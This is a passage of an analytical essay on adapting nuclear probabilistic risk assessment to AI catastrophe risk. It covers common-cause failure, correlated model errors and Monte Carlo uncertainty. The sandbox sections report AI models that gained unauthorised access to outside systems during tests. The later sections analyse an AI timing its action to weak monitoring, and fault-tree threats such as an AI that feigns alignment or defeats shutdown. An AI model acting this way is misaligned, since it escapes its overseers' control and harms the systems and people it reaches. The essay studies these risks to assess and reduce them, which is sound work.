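The design wave would have stopped two metres below the equipment, so the engineers concluded that a tsunami could not flood it. The 40% rule gave the right answer in 2011 when applied to the real wave height. By the same rule, an incoming wave of just over 7.1 metres, only a quarter higher than the design wave, would have reached the equipment. Because the engineers made only a yes-or-no comparison, a tsunami branch in an event tree seemed unnecessary. Including one would have required them to estimate how likely a wave that high was.

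People had foreseen how the accident would end, though not the sequence that led to it. In 1983 Jan Beyea discussed core melts caused by a failure of emergency cooling. In 2010 a member of Japan's parliament asked the government to prepare for a reactor that couldn't get rid of its heat after shutdown. The head of the nuclear safety agency replied that this was "theoretically possible" but "nearly unthinkable". Neither warning, as Shinozuka reports them, mentioned a tsunami. Shinozuka finds it understandable that nobody foresaw this particular sequence, but that seems too generous given these warnings.

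"Nearly unthinkable" is a judgment about which scenarios deserve analysis, and every industry has to make such judgments. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer explains that engineers look for the worst *credible* scenario. In oil and gas, an exploding reactor vessel is credible but a meteor strike on the plant isn't. Without such a rule, the list of scenarios would never end. But the rule adds opinion to an analysis whose structure otherwise comes from drawings, and the opinion used at Fukushima was wrong.

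Shinozuka proposes relying less on the list of accident scenarios. Portable equipment, such as mobile pumps, could cool a reactor no matter what had disabled the normal systems. Engineers could also test this equipment repeatedly, which they can't do with a one-in-a-million accident. Shinozuka admits that it may be impossible to build a device that stops a meltdown once it has begun.

### Looking for a boundary around AI

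Jackson and colleagues, reporting on their workshop in September 2026, write that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways a system might fail. Advanced AI systems, they say, by contrast have general-purpose abilities and work in open-ended settings, so new abilities can bring failures that nobody had thought to list. The harm also depends on how people use the systems.

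The Lewis review and Fukushima suggest that the difference is more one of degree, since nobody can prove a reactor analysis complete either. But a reactor analyst can argue that the omissions are small by pointing to the few ways in which fuel can overheat and to years of operation without unexpected accident precursors. Nobody has found a physical step, comparable to fuel melting, that every route to an AI catastrophe would have to include.

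The workshop participants had no objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Coverage is partial even for computer crime, where analysts can use established catalogues of attackers' methods, and it is harder to judge for loss of control, which has no past cases to learn from. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many current models give something like a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help people compare safeguards or find the worst of the listed scenarios, but it is much less useful to a regulator deciding whether the risk is below some limit.

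An estimate that omits scenarios is sure to be a lower bound only if its figures for the listed scenarios are right. Suppose a model has three scenarios at 2% each, when each should be 0.5%, and omits others worth 2.5% in total. The model's estimate is 6%, but the true figure is about 4%. WASH-1400 may have been a real case, since it omitted sequences but, if the industry's reply was right, still overstated the risk. Carlsmith's description of the six-premise product as a lower bound needs the same qualification.

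### Listing hazards by aspects of the system

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to fill the list. In its method, assessors work through the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, its affordances (the tools and access it has), and the parts of society where harm could occur, instead of starting from the handful of scenarios that everybody already discusses.

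For each aspect, the assessor asks what harm it could make possible, alone or in combination with other aspects. The assessor considers incompetence as well as competence, because a system can do damage by performing a task badly. The assessor then traces paths forward from the system to society, as in an event tree, and backward from a harm to the abilities it would require, as in a fault tree. Finally, the assessor estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and records the assumptions behind each estimate.

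Wisakanto and colleagues explain why they don't simply draw a fault tree. An analyst of an electricity grid can diagram the generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates. Analysts can't divide a neural network into components this way, and its developers may retrain it after the assessment. It may also fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing one to analysing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

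Going through the aspects one by one should catch hazards that a general discussion would miss, but the aspects can combine in many ways. Forty aspects would form 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three. Reactor analysts can handle far more combinations, as in the tree with 64 million cut sets, because the tree determines which ones cause the top event. An AI assessor has to judge the combinations individually or decide which to skip. The categories are also the assessors' own, with no drawing to check them against, so assessors could still miss a hazard that fits none of them. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method can guarantee safety and recommend leaving a generous margin for unforeseen risks.

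### Treating loss of control as a control problem

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using fault trees or event trees. They argue that those methods trace an accident to failed parts and a clear triggering event, whereas people could lose control of AI gradually while every part worked as designed. They also saw no basis for assigning probabilities, because there is no established way to divide loss of control into steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of how AI systems are inclined to behave are still immature.

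Systems-theoretic methods start from the people and machines that are supposed to keep a process safe. The analyst asks what each of them can do, what information reaches them and whether they can act in time. Carlucci and colleagues applied three such methods to an imaginary AI company, based on public documents, that lets an AI agent work on its own software.

The first method was to search published safety policies for gaps. The policies named someone who could extend the use of a system before an audit, but no one who could reduce it. With the second, Carlucci and colleagues looked for safety measures that could fail even if no component broke. For example, an order to stop an agent might come too late because a warning sat in a queue or the company's approval process was slow.

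The third method concerns ordinary work that gradually weakens safeguards. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation first may check only that the code matches it, without judging the code independently. As the agent writes more of the company's software and tests, its mistakes can become part of the standard reviewers use to judge its later work.

These are plausible problems, and a fault tree built from component failures could easily omit them. The analysis also has a clear boundary, the edge of the company, but this excludes losses to society, including deaths and the loss of human control over the planet. Carlucci and colleagues argue that mixing company and societal losses would make the analysis too diffuse. Their choice leaves out the outcome that Carlsmith's chain is about. The third method also assumes that everybody and everything is doing its best under imperfect conditions,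 so it would not cover an AI that deliberately evaded its monitors.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different people working from the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They also decline to rank their hazards by likelihood or severity, because estimates from public information would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". A company with its own incident records could take the analysis further.

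### Isolated tests and how they leaked

An isolated test environment, or sandbox, is the closest equivalent in AI to an engineered boundary. Developers run a model on computers that cannot reach the internet and give it a fixed set of files, programs and simulated targets. They can then list everything the model can reach, much as an engineer can list everything connected to a pump. They can also record what the model does and repeat the test.

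That list is right only if the isolation works. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One outside partner had built all the tests involved. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

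The testers wrongly assumed that the connection was closed, much as Fukushima's engineers wrongly assumed that the ground would stay dry, so neither group had prepared for the alternative. Anthropic says that its testing before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted area.

A failure rate is harder to calculate for these leaks than for diesel failures. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem, and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs. But Anthropic had missed a group of runs that also had internet access, and one of those contained the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.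 The numerator and the denominator both changed within weeks. All four incidents also involved the same partner, so they are weak evidence about how often isolation fails elsewhere.

Isolation can also fail in other ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude model, deliberately given internet access, took unauthorised actions there. At OpenAI, models got around controls meant to isolate them and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed them to target the company. Unlike the sea against a sea wall, a model trying to complete a task may search for a gap. The chance that a sandbox fails therefore depends on the model inside it, and a record from weaker models could make the sandbox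 look safer than it is.

OpenAI responded by rearranging its networks so that one compromised computing job could not, by itself, open a path to the internet or to internal systems, SecurityWeek reported. In fault-tree terms, OpenAI was trying to eliminate minimal cut sets with only one member. In October, the company announced that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

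OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This covers part of the delay that worried Carlucci and colleagues, but the 35 seconds don't include the time a person or an automatic monitor takes to notice the problem.

These rules resemble the deterministic side of nuclear safety, although OpenAI can't yet support them with the same kind of proof. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about risk, as a goal. It says that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. Touzet and colleagues attribute the difficulty to training, which fits a model's internal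 structure to data and leaves its developers without a full blueprint of how it works. Nobody can yet calculate what a model will try to do in the way an engineer can calculate whether a pump will keep up with a broken pipe.

### Which premises a test boundary can inform

Isolated tests fit Barrett and Baum's fault tree better than Carlsmith's chain, because containment failure is one of the fault tree's six conditions. The tests could still provide evidence about some of Carlsmith's premises.

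| Carlsmith's premise | What isolated tests could add | What they leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feasibility | Which dangerous tasks current systems can plan and carry out | What will be possible and affordable by 2070 |
| Incentives | Very little | What companies and governments stand to gain |
| Alignment difficulty | How often a model breaks its instructions, and whether new training helps | Whether it behaves the same way in ordinary use |
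| High-impact failure | How often a model escapes, and how fast its developers can stop it | Who deploys it, with what access, and how damage spreads |
| Disempowerment | Very little | Whether people notice and recover in time |
| Catastrophe | Nothing | What a future without human control would be worth |

The evidence is best for the period before deployment. After that, the system boundary largely disappears, because customers want a system that can use their files, accounts and internet connections. Anthropic says researchers don't yet know how to build tests that give a representative picture of how a system will behave in use.

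Deployment by competing firms is even harder to test, since one company's sandbox holds only that company's models. Suppose ten companies have dangerous systems. Five are careful and each have a 1% chance of losing control, while the other five each have a 10% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one company loses control is 44%. If the careful companies reduced their own risk to zero, that chance would fall only to 41%. An analyst would probably have good test records from the careful companies and very little from the others.

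## Failures that depend on one another

The 44% chance that at least one of the ten companies loses control and the 0.0001 chance that both of the imaginary plant's generators fail are correct only if the failures are independent. Dependence would lower the first figure and raise the second. If one flaw in a widely used training method caused all the companies' failures, the chance that at least one lost control could be as low as 10%, although five or more would then lose control together. The chance of losing both generators goes up if a single cause can stop them both.

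Reactors rely on backups, so analysts worry mostly about causes that disable several systems at once. They model shared equipment in the fault tree, calculate heat and water flow to account for physical effects, and use records of past events to account for common-cause failure.

### Shared equipment and physical effects

Shared equipment is the easiest dependence to handle because the minimal cut sets count a shared valve's failure only once. The analyst needs an accurate drawing but no extra data.

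Physical effects take more work, because engineers must calculate how much heat the fuel gives off and how fast water is leaving. They use these results to set success criteria, the minimum equipment needed to keep the fuel cool. Suppose a plant has three emergency pumps, each with an independent 0.01 chance of failing. After a small pipe break, one pump can replace the lost water, so cooling fails only if all three pumps fail, which has a probability of one in a million. After a larger break, the plant needs two pumps, so cooling fails if any two fail. The probability of that is about 3 in 10,000, roughly 300 times as high, even though each pump is as reliable as before.

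Analysts can use the same calculations to estimate how long operators have to restore cooling. Fuel keeps producing heat after the nuclear reaction stops. If it produces 40 megawatts, and boiling a kilogram of water takes about 2.3 megajoules, roughly 63 tonnes of water boil away each hour. With 125 tonnes of water above the fuel, the operators have about two hours. A leak that doubled the rate of water loss would halve that time, and people in a hurry make more mistakes. An analyst who used the same probability of operator error with and without the leak would miss this dependence.

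### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were sealing a hole where cables passed through a wall. The plant kept the air pressure slightly higher on one side of the wall, and according to the NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975), the crew was using a candle flame to check the airflow through a temporary seal. The draught pulled the flame into the polyurethane foam seal, and the fire spread to the cables. The NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) records that thousands of cables burned for about seven and a half hours, disabling all of reactor Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and many of Unit 2's.

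The fire damaged both of the plant's redundant sets of safety equipment, which Nuclear Engineering International reports was unexpected. The control panel also gave false indications, so the fire made the operators' job harder while disabling their equipment. The NRC notes that regulators had already published guidance in February 1974 on keeping safety circuits apart.

Unit 1 still had a condensate booster pump, which was not part of the emergency equipment. It could deliver water only at low pressure, so the operators had to open relief valves first. An NRC event tree of the accident includes a later stage at which the relief valves failed closed. The pump still worked, but it could not cool the reactor until the crew got the valves working again. What is Nuclear's *The Browns Ferry Fire* adds that the control rod drive pumps also supplied water, and that the water level fell from its normal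 height of about five metres above the fuel. The crew's improvising prevented damage to the reactor.

Lochbaum (2016) concludes in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that "a common cause can defeat multiple barriers". If four cooling systems each have a one in 100 chance of failing, multiplying gives a one in 100 million chance of losing all four, but that figure is worthless if their cables run through the same room, where one fire could disable them all. Once an analyst knows the cable routes, the fault tree can include that fire as a single basic event. Shared causes that nobody has identified are harder to allow for.

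### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Two diesel generators might fail together because of bad fuel, a maintenance mistake or a shared design defect. Analysts can't list every such cause, so they estimate from past events how often similar components fail together. An event counts as a common-cause failure in the NRC's database only if the components fail or degrade in the same system at the same plant, within a limited time and from a single shared cause. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) explain in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* that the cause must not be the failure of equipment outside the component's boundary. Those failures belong in the fault tree, so including them here too would count them twice.

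The simplest method is the beta factor, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits to Fleming and describes as still the default in international safety standards. It is the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes that disable the whole group:

β = rate of common-cause failures / total failure rate of one component

If each of two generators has a total failure probability Q, then:

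P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term is for a shared cause, and the second is for two independent failures that happen to coincide. For the imaginary plant, Q is 0.01. With β at 0.05, the result is:

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059

If just one generator failure in 20 has a shared cause, the chance of losing both generators rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0006, and the accident frequency rises from 3 in 10 million to about 18 in 10 million per year. Both are about six times higher, although neither generator has become less reliable.

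The beta factor also changes what the owner should do. If failures were independent, a third generator would make the loss of all power a hundred times less likely. With β at 0.05, a third generator lowers the probability only from 0.00059 to 0.0005, because the shared causes would stop it too. The owner would probably gain more by buying a different kind of generator, or by having a different crew maintain each of the existing two.

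### What the diesel records show

The beta factor is crude for larger groups, since it treats every shared cause as disabling all the components. A maintenance mistake might affect two generators out of four. US analysts therefore mostly use alpha factors, which divide failure events by how many components each one involved:

α_k = events in which exactly k components failed / all failure events in the group

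A pair of generators has two alpha factors, α₁ and α₂, which add up to 1. Ma and Kvarfordt estimated them from events between 2006 and 2020.

| Diesel failure | Independent failures | Common-cause events | α₂ for a pair | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does not start | 153.4 | 1 | 0.0083 | 0.0009 to 0.022 |
| Stops in the first hour | 181.6 | 2 | 0.0056 | 0.0001 to 0.020 |
| Stops later | 181.6 | 3 | 0.0138 | 0.0022 to 0.033 |

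(The first count differs from the 136 failures to start in the laboratory's reliability data, which it compiled separately.)

One event is very little to go on, so the estimate also uses a prior based on many kinds of component. The prior is equivalent to 0.469 common-cause events and 22.4 independent ones. For failures to start, this gives:

α₂ = (0.469 + 1) / (0.469 + 1 + 22.4 + 153.4) = 0.0083

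Multiplying α₂ by the 0.0022 chance that a generator doesn't start gives a probability of about 0.000018 that a shared cause keeps both from starting. The probability that both fail independently is only 0.000005. Shared causes therefore account for most of the risk of losing both generators, even though they are behind fewer than 1% of the failure events.

For a pair of generators, α₂ equals β, so the 5% in the earlier example is several times too high for modern US diesels. With a β of 0.0083, the imaginary plant's chance of losing both generators would be about 0.00018, not quite double what it would be if the failures were independent.

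*Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) lists the six events behind the table. Every generator in the group failed in only two of them. In a 2008 event, one of five generators failed, and analysts judged the other four slightly degraded, scoring each 0.1. When converted to a plant with two generators, the event counts as about 0.05 of a double failure. The database therefore records events as analysts interpreted them. Another engineer could reasonably have chosen a different score, but could also look up the event and dispute the one given.

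The estimated probability of a joint failure also depends on the testing schedule. Degonish, who works for the power company Vistra, points out that the records don't show whether a plant tests its diesel generators together or at different times. Separate tests give twice as many chances to catch a shared fault for the same number of starts. If plants had tested both generators together, the same record would imply about twice the probability of a joint failure. Degonish infers from the plants' operating rules that they test the generators separately, which supports the lower figure.

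α₂ can be much higher for other equipment. Ma and Kvarfordt's highest value, about 15%, is for the screens that keep debris out of the cooling water, when extreme conditions outside the plant clog them. Neighbouring screens stand in the same water, so the same conditions can clog several at once.

Common-cause events of all kinds fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. The decline is good for safety, but it leaves analysts with less data, so the prior has more influence on the result. Pooling data across countries helps a little. Several governments have exchanged records of such events since 1994, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE Project Report*.

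Another weakness is that an alpha factor doesn't depend on why a component failed. Suppose a generator fails because of a fault that couldn't affect a second, identical generator. The alpha factor still gives the usual chance that the second has failed too. The industry has complained that this can bias assessments of real events. *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) proposes separate factors for different kinds of link between components. The NRC accepts in *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* that current practice may sometimes overestimate the danger.

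### Premises with a shared cause

The premises of an AI argument can also have a shared cause. Suppose an argument has two premises, and alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Each premise has a 0.9 chance of being true if alignment is hard and a 0.1 chance if it is easy, and the premises are otherwise independent.

Averaged over the two possibilities, each premise has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the premises usually stand or fall together, so the right calculation works out each case first:

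0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.405 + 0.005 = 0.41

The chance that both premises are true is 41%. With six such premises, multiplying the averages would give 1.6%, but the right answer would be about 27%.

A chain of premises avoids this error if each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Learning that the first premise is true raises the probability that alignment is hard from 0.5 to 0.9. The second premise then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the probability that both are true is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. Carlsmith asks for this kind of conditional probability.

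The 0.82 is hard to elicit because people, as Yudkowsky argued, tend to adjust too little for the earlier steps. Somebody who starts at 0.5 and revises only halfway, to 0.66, ends up with 33%. When one generator has failed, an analyst can look up how often its twin failed as well, but there is no record of past cases in which Carlsmith's first premise held.

Dependence can also make the product too high. Suppose the second premise is likely when the first is unlikely, so its probability is 0.1 in the hard case and 0.9 in the easy one. The averages still multiply to 25%, but the correct probability is 9%. This could happen if early AI accidents frightened governments into preventing worse ones. Whether the product is too high or too low therefore depends on how people respond to danger, which is one of the things Carlsmith and the reviewers disagree about.

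One remedy would be to ask forecasters about the hidden condition directly. They would first estimate how likely alignment is to be hard, then how likely each premise is if alignment is hard and if it is not. For six premises this takes 13 numbers instead of six, and it works only if the difficulty of alignment is the main thing connecting them. Bayesian networks allow for more connections. Jackson and colleagues say an advantage of these networks is that they make dependencies explicit, whereas simpler models often treat the variables as independent or only weakly related. But if each of six yes-or-no premises could depend on all the earlier ones, a complete network would need 63 probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues warn that experts already struggle to give well-calibrated estimates.

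### What the reviewers' answers reveal

The probabilities that reviewers gave to Carlsmith's six premises seem at first to offer some data on dependence. Across reviewers, the correlation is positive for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, so a reviewer who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too.

All 15 correlations come from the same few people, so they aren't independent. If they were, and each were equally likely to be positive or negative, there would be only a 0.4% chance of 13 or more being positive. The count also includes Soares, whose combined figures somebody had to divide evenly among the premises, which makes the answers look more alike than they might have otherwise.

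Even a perfect correlation between reviewers' estimates for different premises would describe the reviewers, not show that the events depend on one another. For example, two people might be asked for the chance of heads on each of two coins from different mints. One thinks that most coins favour heads and says 80% for both. The other thinks that most favour tails and says 20% for both. Their estimates for the two coins are perfectly correlated, but neither coin affects the other. Conversely, if every reviewer gave the same estimates, there would be no variation to correlate, yet the premises could still share a cause.

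The pattern may be indirect evidence that the premises are linked. If the reviewers differ because some are convinced that alignment is hard and others that it is easy, then someone who can't tell which group is right should treat the premises as linked, for the reason given in the two-world example. The order of steps therefore matters when combining the reviewers' answers. Suppose one reviewer gives both premises a probability of 0.9 and another gives both 0.1. Averaging their answers for each premise and then multiplying gives 25%, whereas multiplying each reviewer's answers first and then averaging the results gives 41%.

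### Errors that language models share

Language models might provide a better counterpart to common-cause data, because researchers can give many models the same thousands of questions and count how often they fail together. The closest parallel in reactors is software, because copies of one program tend to fail on the same input. In *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, Liu and Ma (2026) name common-cause failure as a particular challenge for digital control systems.

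Engineers can reduce common-cause failure by using equipment of different types or from different manufacturers. Using different language models helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. So as models improve, a second model may become a less independent check on the first.

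Later measurements also show that language models' failures depend on one another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models and found that majority voting improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent.

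Measuring pairs of models isn't enough to show how often a whole group will fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. Given how often the models failed in pairs, a standard statistical model predicted about 2%. (Chen calls the rate at which all the models fail beta, but it isn't the nuclear beta factor.)

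Knowing how often each pair of systems fails together is not enough to work out how often all three do. Suppose three systems each fail half of the time, and the first two are independent. If the third fails exactly when the first two both fail or both work, all three fail together a quarter of the time. If it fails exactly when only one of the first two fails, the three never fail together. Any two of the systems are independent in both cases. Alpha factors avoid this problem because analysts count triple failures separately from double ones.

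*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies a form of the beta factor to a system in which three AI agents vote. The system fails if a shared cause defeats all three agents or if at least two fail separately. If each agent fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, the vote fails 2.8% of the time. If half of each agent's failures have a shared cause, the vote fails about 5.7% of the time, and adding agents cannot bring that below 5%. Adding agents also doesn't protect against a failure in the component that combines the votes.

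These findings also matter when language models are used as simulated experts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three leading models answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging three forecasts reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. For three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent number is about 2.1.

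Other researchers can repeat these measurements, which cover far more failures than the six events in the diesel records. But a difficult mathematics problem is a different kind of shared cause from bad fuel, and some of the questions that every model fails may have errors in the answer key. The measured failures are also mistakes on exam questions, programming tasks and forecasts. To estimate the chance that containment fails in Barrett and Baum's fault tree, an analyst would instead want to know how often several AI monitors all miss the same harmful action. Researchers could measure that with planted examples, as Efroni did for cheating.

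### Opponents who look for the weak point

Unlike fire or contaminated fuel, a saboteur could use the list of minimal cut sets to choose what to break. The industry's record of diesel starts would then be almost useless for estimating the chance of losing both generators on the same night.

The NRC's safety goals, adopted in 1986, apply to reactor accidents and do not address sabotage, as an NRC paper on revising them confirms. The agency defended a similar omission in court after a citizens' group objected that the environmental statement for the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania did not consider sabotage separately. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* summarises the agency's view as being that existing techniques offered no meaningful basis for measuring sabotage risk. The Third Circuit (1989), a federal appeals court, ruled for the NRC because the group had not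 produced enough evidence to support its claim. A reactor's calculated accident frequency therefore assumes that nobody is trying to cause an accident, and the omission of sabotage is not evidence that it is unlikely.

The US Department of Homeland Security has since used PRA to assess nuclear terrorism, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). Officials responsible for nuclear security also divide a terrorist plot into acquiring, processing, assembling and using nuclear material, which is much like a conditional-premise chain. The National Academies describe game theory as a standard approach for intelligent opponents. The analyst works out what each side would do given what it knows and wants, instead of assigning each action a fixed probability. The results are only as good as the analyst's knowledge of the opponent. A newer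 method, adversarial risk analysis, uses probabilities to represent uncertainty about the opponent, but it works best when there are few opponents and analysts know their aims and abilities fairly well. Narrower questions are often easier to answer, the National Academies add, such as whether a detector at a border crossing will register a given amount of radiation.

A simple example shows how much difference an opponent makes. Suppose a computer network has ten entry points. Eight would let an intruder in 0.1% of the time, one 15% of the time and one 20% of the time. An intruder who picks an entry point at random and tries once gets in 3.6% of the time. An intruder who can find the weakest entry point gets in 20% of the time. If the owner then makes that entry point as secure as the best eight, the random intruder's chance falls by more than half, to 1.6%, but the intruder who can find the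 weakest remaining entry point still gets in 15% of the time.

The NRC's goals leave out accidents in which something intelligent works against the safeguards, but such an accident is close to the central case in Carlsmith's argument. Analysts also know less about the aims of the AI in that case than about those of most human opponents.

An opponent can choose when to act as well as what to target, which links Carlsmith's premises about high-impact failure and disempowerment. Suppose a company's monitoring is good on nine days out of ten, and on those days people would fail to recover from a dangerous AI failure only 1% of the time. On the tenth day the monitoring is poor, and they would fail to recover half of the time. If the failure happens on a random day, the chance that they don't recover is about 6%. If the AI can tell the days apart and waits for a bad one, the chance is 50%. The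 chain rule still works if the forecaster uses the 50% figure. A forecaster who estimated this chance from ordinary industrial accidents would get something closer to 6%.

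## Carrying uncertainty through the calculation

A forecaster who can't decide between 6% and 50% for one step should also be unsure about the total. Reactor analysts have this problem with almost every input to a fault tree, because each has a range around it. The imaginary plant's accident frequency of 3 in 10 million per year came from one figure each for the grid, the generators and the backup cooling. An analyst has to combine the ranges for these inputs to find out how far off that frequency could be.

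Setting every input to the top of its range would usually exaggerate the uncertainty, since unrelated errors seldom all point the same way. Analysts instead use Monte Carlo simulation. They give each input a distribution, let a computer draw a value from each one at random, calculate the result and repeat this thousands of times. In one run, the computer might draw 0.041 grid failures per year, a 0.007 chance that a generator fails and a 0.16 chance that the backup cooling fails. The accident frequency in that run is:

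0.041 × 0.007 × 0.007 × 0.16 = 3.2 in 10 million per year

Each run gives a different answer. When the runs are finished, the analyst sorts the results from lowest to highest. The middle result is the median, and the 90% interval is the range that remains after leaving out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

The random draws add a small error to the average, equal to the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of runs. With 10,000 runs, this error is a hundredth of the standard deviation. More runs reduce it further, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about the generators.

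The NRC's current advice on uncertainty is in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). It separates uncertainty about the inputs, which Monte Carlo simulation handles, from uncertainty about the model and about what the model leaves out. For example, an analyst may have to assume that operators will switch off unneeded equipment in time to save the batteries. The analyst tests this assumption by changing it and recalculating. The 90% interval from a reactor analysis therefore doesn't cover everything that could be wrong with the analysis.

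When the NRC compares a result with a safety limit, it generally uses the mean of the runs. Drouin and colleagues note that in typical reactor analyses the mean is higher than 70% to 80% of the results, because a minority of very high results pulls it up. Anything that affects those high results can therefore determine whether a plant meets the limit.

### When inputs rest on the same evidence

The run above used 0.007 for both generators because, although they are separate machines, their values come from the same failure records. If those records understate how often this type of generator fails, both values are too low. Apostolakis and Kaplan described this link between inputs, called the state-of-knowledge correlation, in 1981. The NRC's rule is to draw one value per run for all components whose figures come from the same data.

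Suppose the generators' failure probability is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019. The average is 0.01, as before. With separate draws, the average probability of losing both generators is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. With a shared draw, it is:

0.5 × 0.001² + 0.5 × 0.019² = 0.000181

The shared draw gives an answer 81% higher, even though each generator has the same average failure probability as before. In general, if X is the uncertain failure probability:

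average of X² = (average of X)² + variance of X

Separate draws leave out the variance (a measure of spread), which is large when analysts know little about the component. Drouin and colleagues use data from Apostolakis and Kaplan to work through an example in which a system fails if two valves both fail to open. Each valve has an average failure probability of 0.0015. Separate draws give about 2.3 in a million for the system, but the right answer is 6 in a million, 2.7 times as high. Separate draws also make the variance of the result about 50 times too small.

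The correction matters most for components with few recorded failures. For the beta and gamma distributions fitted to the US failure records, using the same draw for two identical components multiplies the average probability that both fail by about 1 + 1/α, where α is roughly the number of failures behind the estimate. For diesel generators that don't start, α is 23.8 and the correction adds only 4%. For generators that stop after the first hour, α is 3.83 and the correction adds 26%. For the check valves that had never failed, α is 0.5, and the correct average is three times as high as separate draws suggest for two valves and 15 times as high for three.

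Unlike common-cause failure, the state-of-knowledge correlation would exist even if the generators were in different countries, provided that analysts used the same records for both. Drouin and colleagues warn that analysts must account for each separately. The two can also apply to different groups of components. A common-cause group might contain the pumps in one system, while every pump of that type in the plant shares the same failure data.

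Ignoring the correlation can also make analysts discard cut sets they should keep. Suppose an analyst drops every cut set with a frequency below one in a billion per year. The analyst would drop a pair of valves that seems to contribute 0.5 in a billion, even though correcting for the correlation would multiply this by 2.7, to 1.35 in a billion.

### A fault tree for losing control of AI

A preprint posted in June 2026 applies Monte Carlo simulation to the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bow-tie diagram, in which a fault tree leads up to the event and an event tree leads away from it. The fault tree has six threats, each with a probability of arising and two or three barriers that might stop it, such as safety audits or shutdown switches. The probability of each path is the threat's probability multiplied by the probability that each barrier fails, and the total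 is the sum of the six paths.

The preprint's best guesses for the inputs, listed in an appendix, are enough to reproduce the sum.

| Threat | Chance that it arises | Chance that each barrier fails | Path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 60%, 40%, 45% | 1.620% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 50%, 55%, 40% | 1.980% |
| AI only pretends to be aligned | 20% | 60%, 50%, 45% | 2.700% |
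| AI's values can no longer be corrected | 12% | 55%, 50%, 45% | 1.485% |
| AI defeats its shutdown mechanisms | 14% | 65%, 60%, 40% | 2.184% |
| People turn an aligned AI into a weapon | 10% | 45%, 55% | 2.475% |
| Total | | | 12.4% |

Adding the paths' probabilities assumes that no two paths happen together. That assumption is odd, since an AI that seeks power may well pretend to be aligned, but it makes little difference here. If the paths were independent, the chance of at least one would be 11.8%.

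The preprint gave each input a low, a middle and a high value and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The median was 12.8%, slightly above the sum of the best guesses because some of the ranges extend further up than down. The 90% interval ran from 11.3% to 14.4%.

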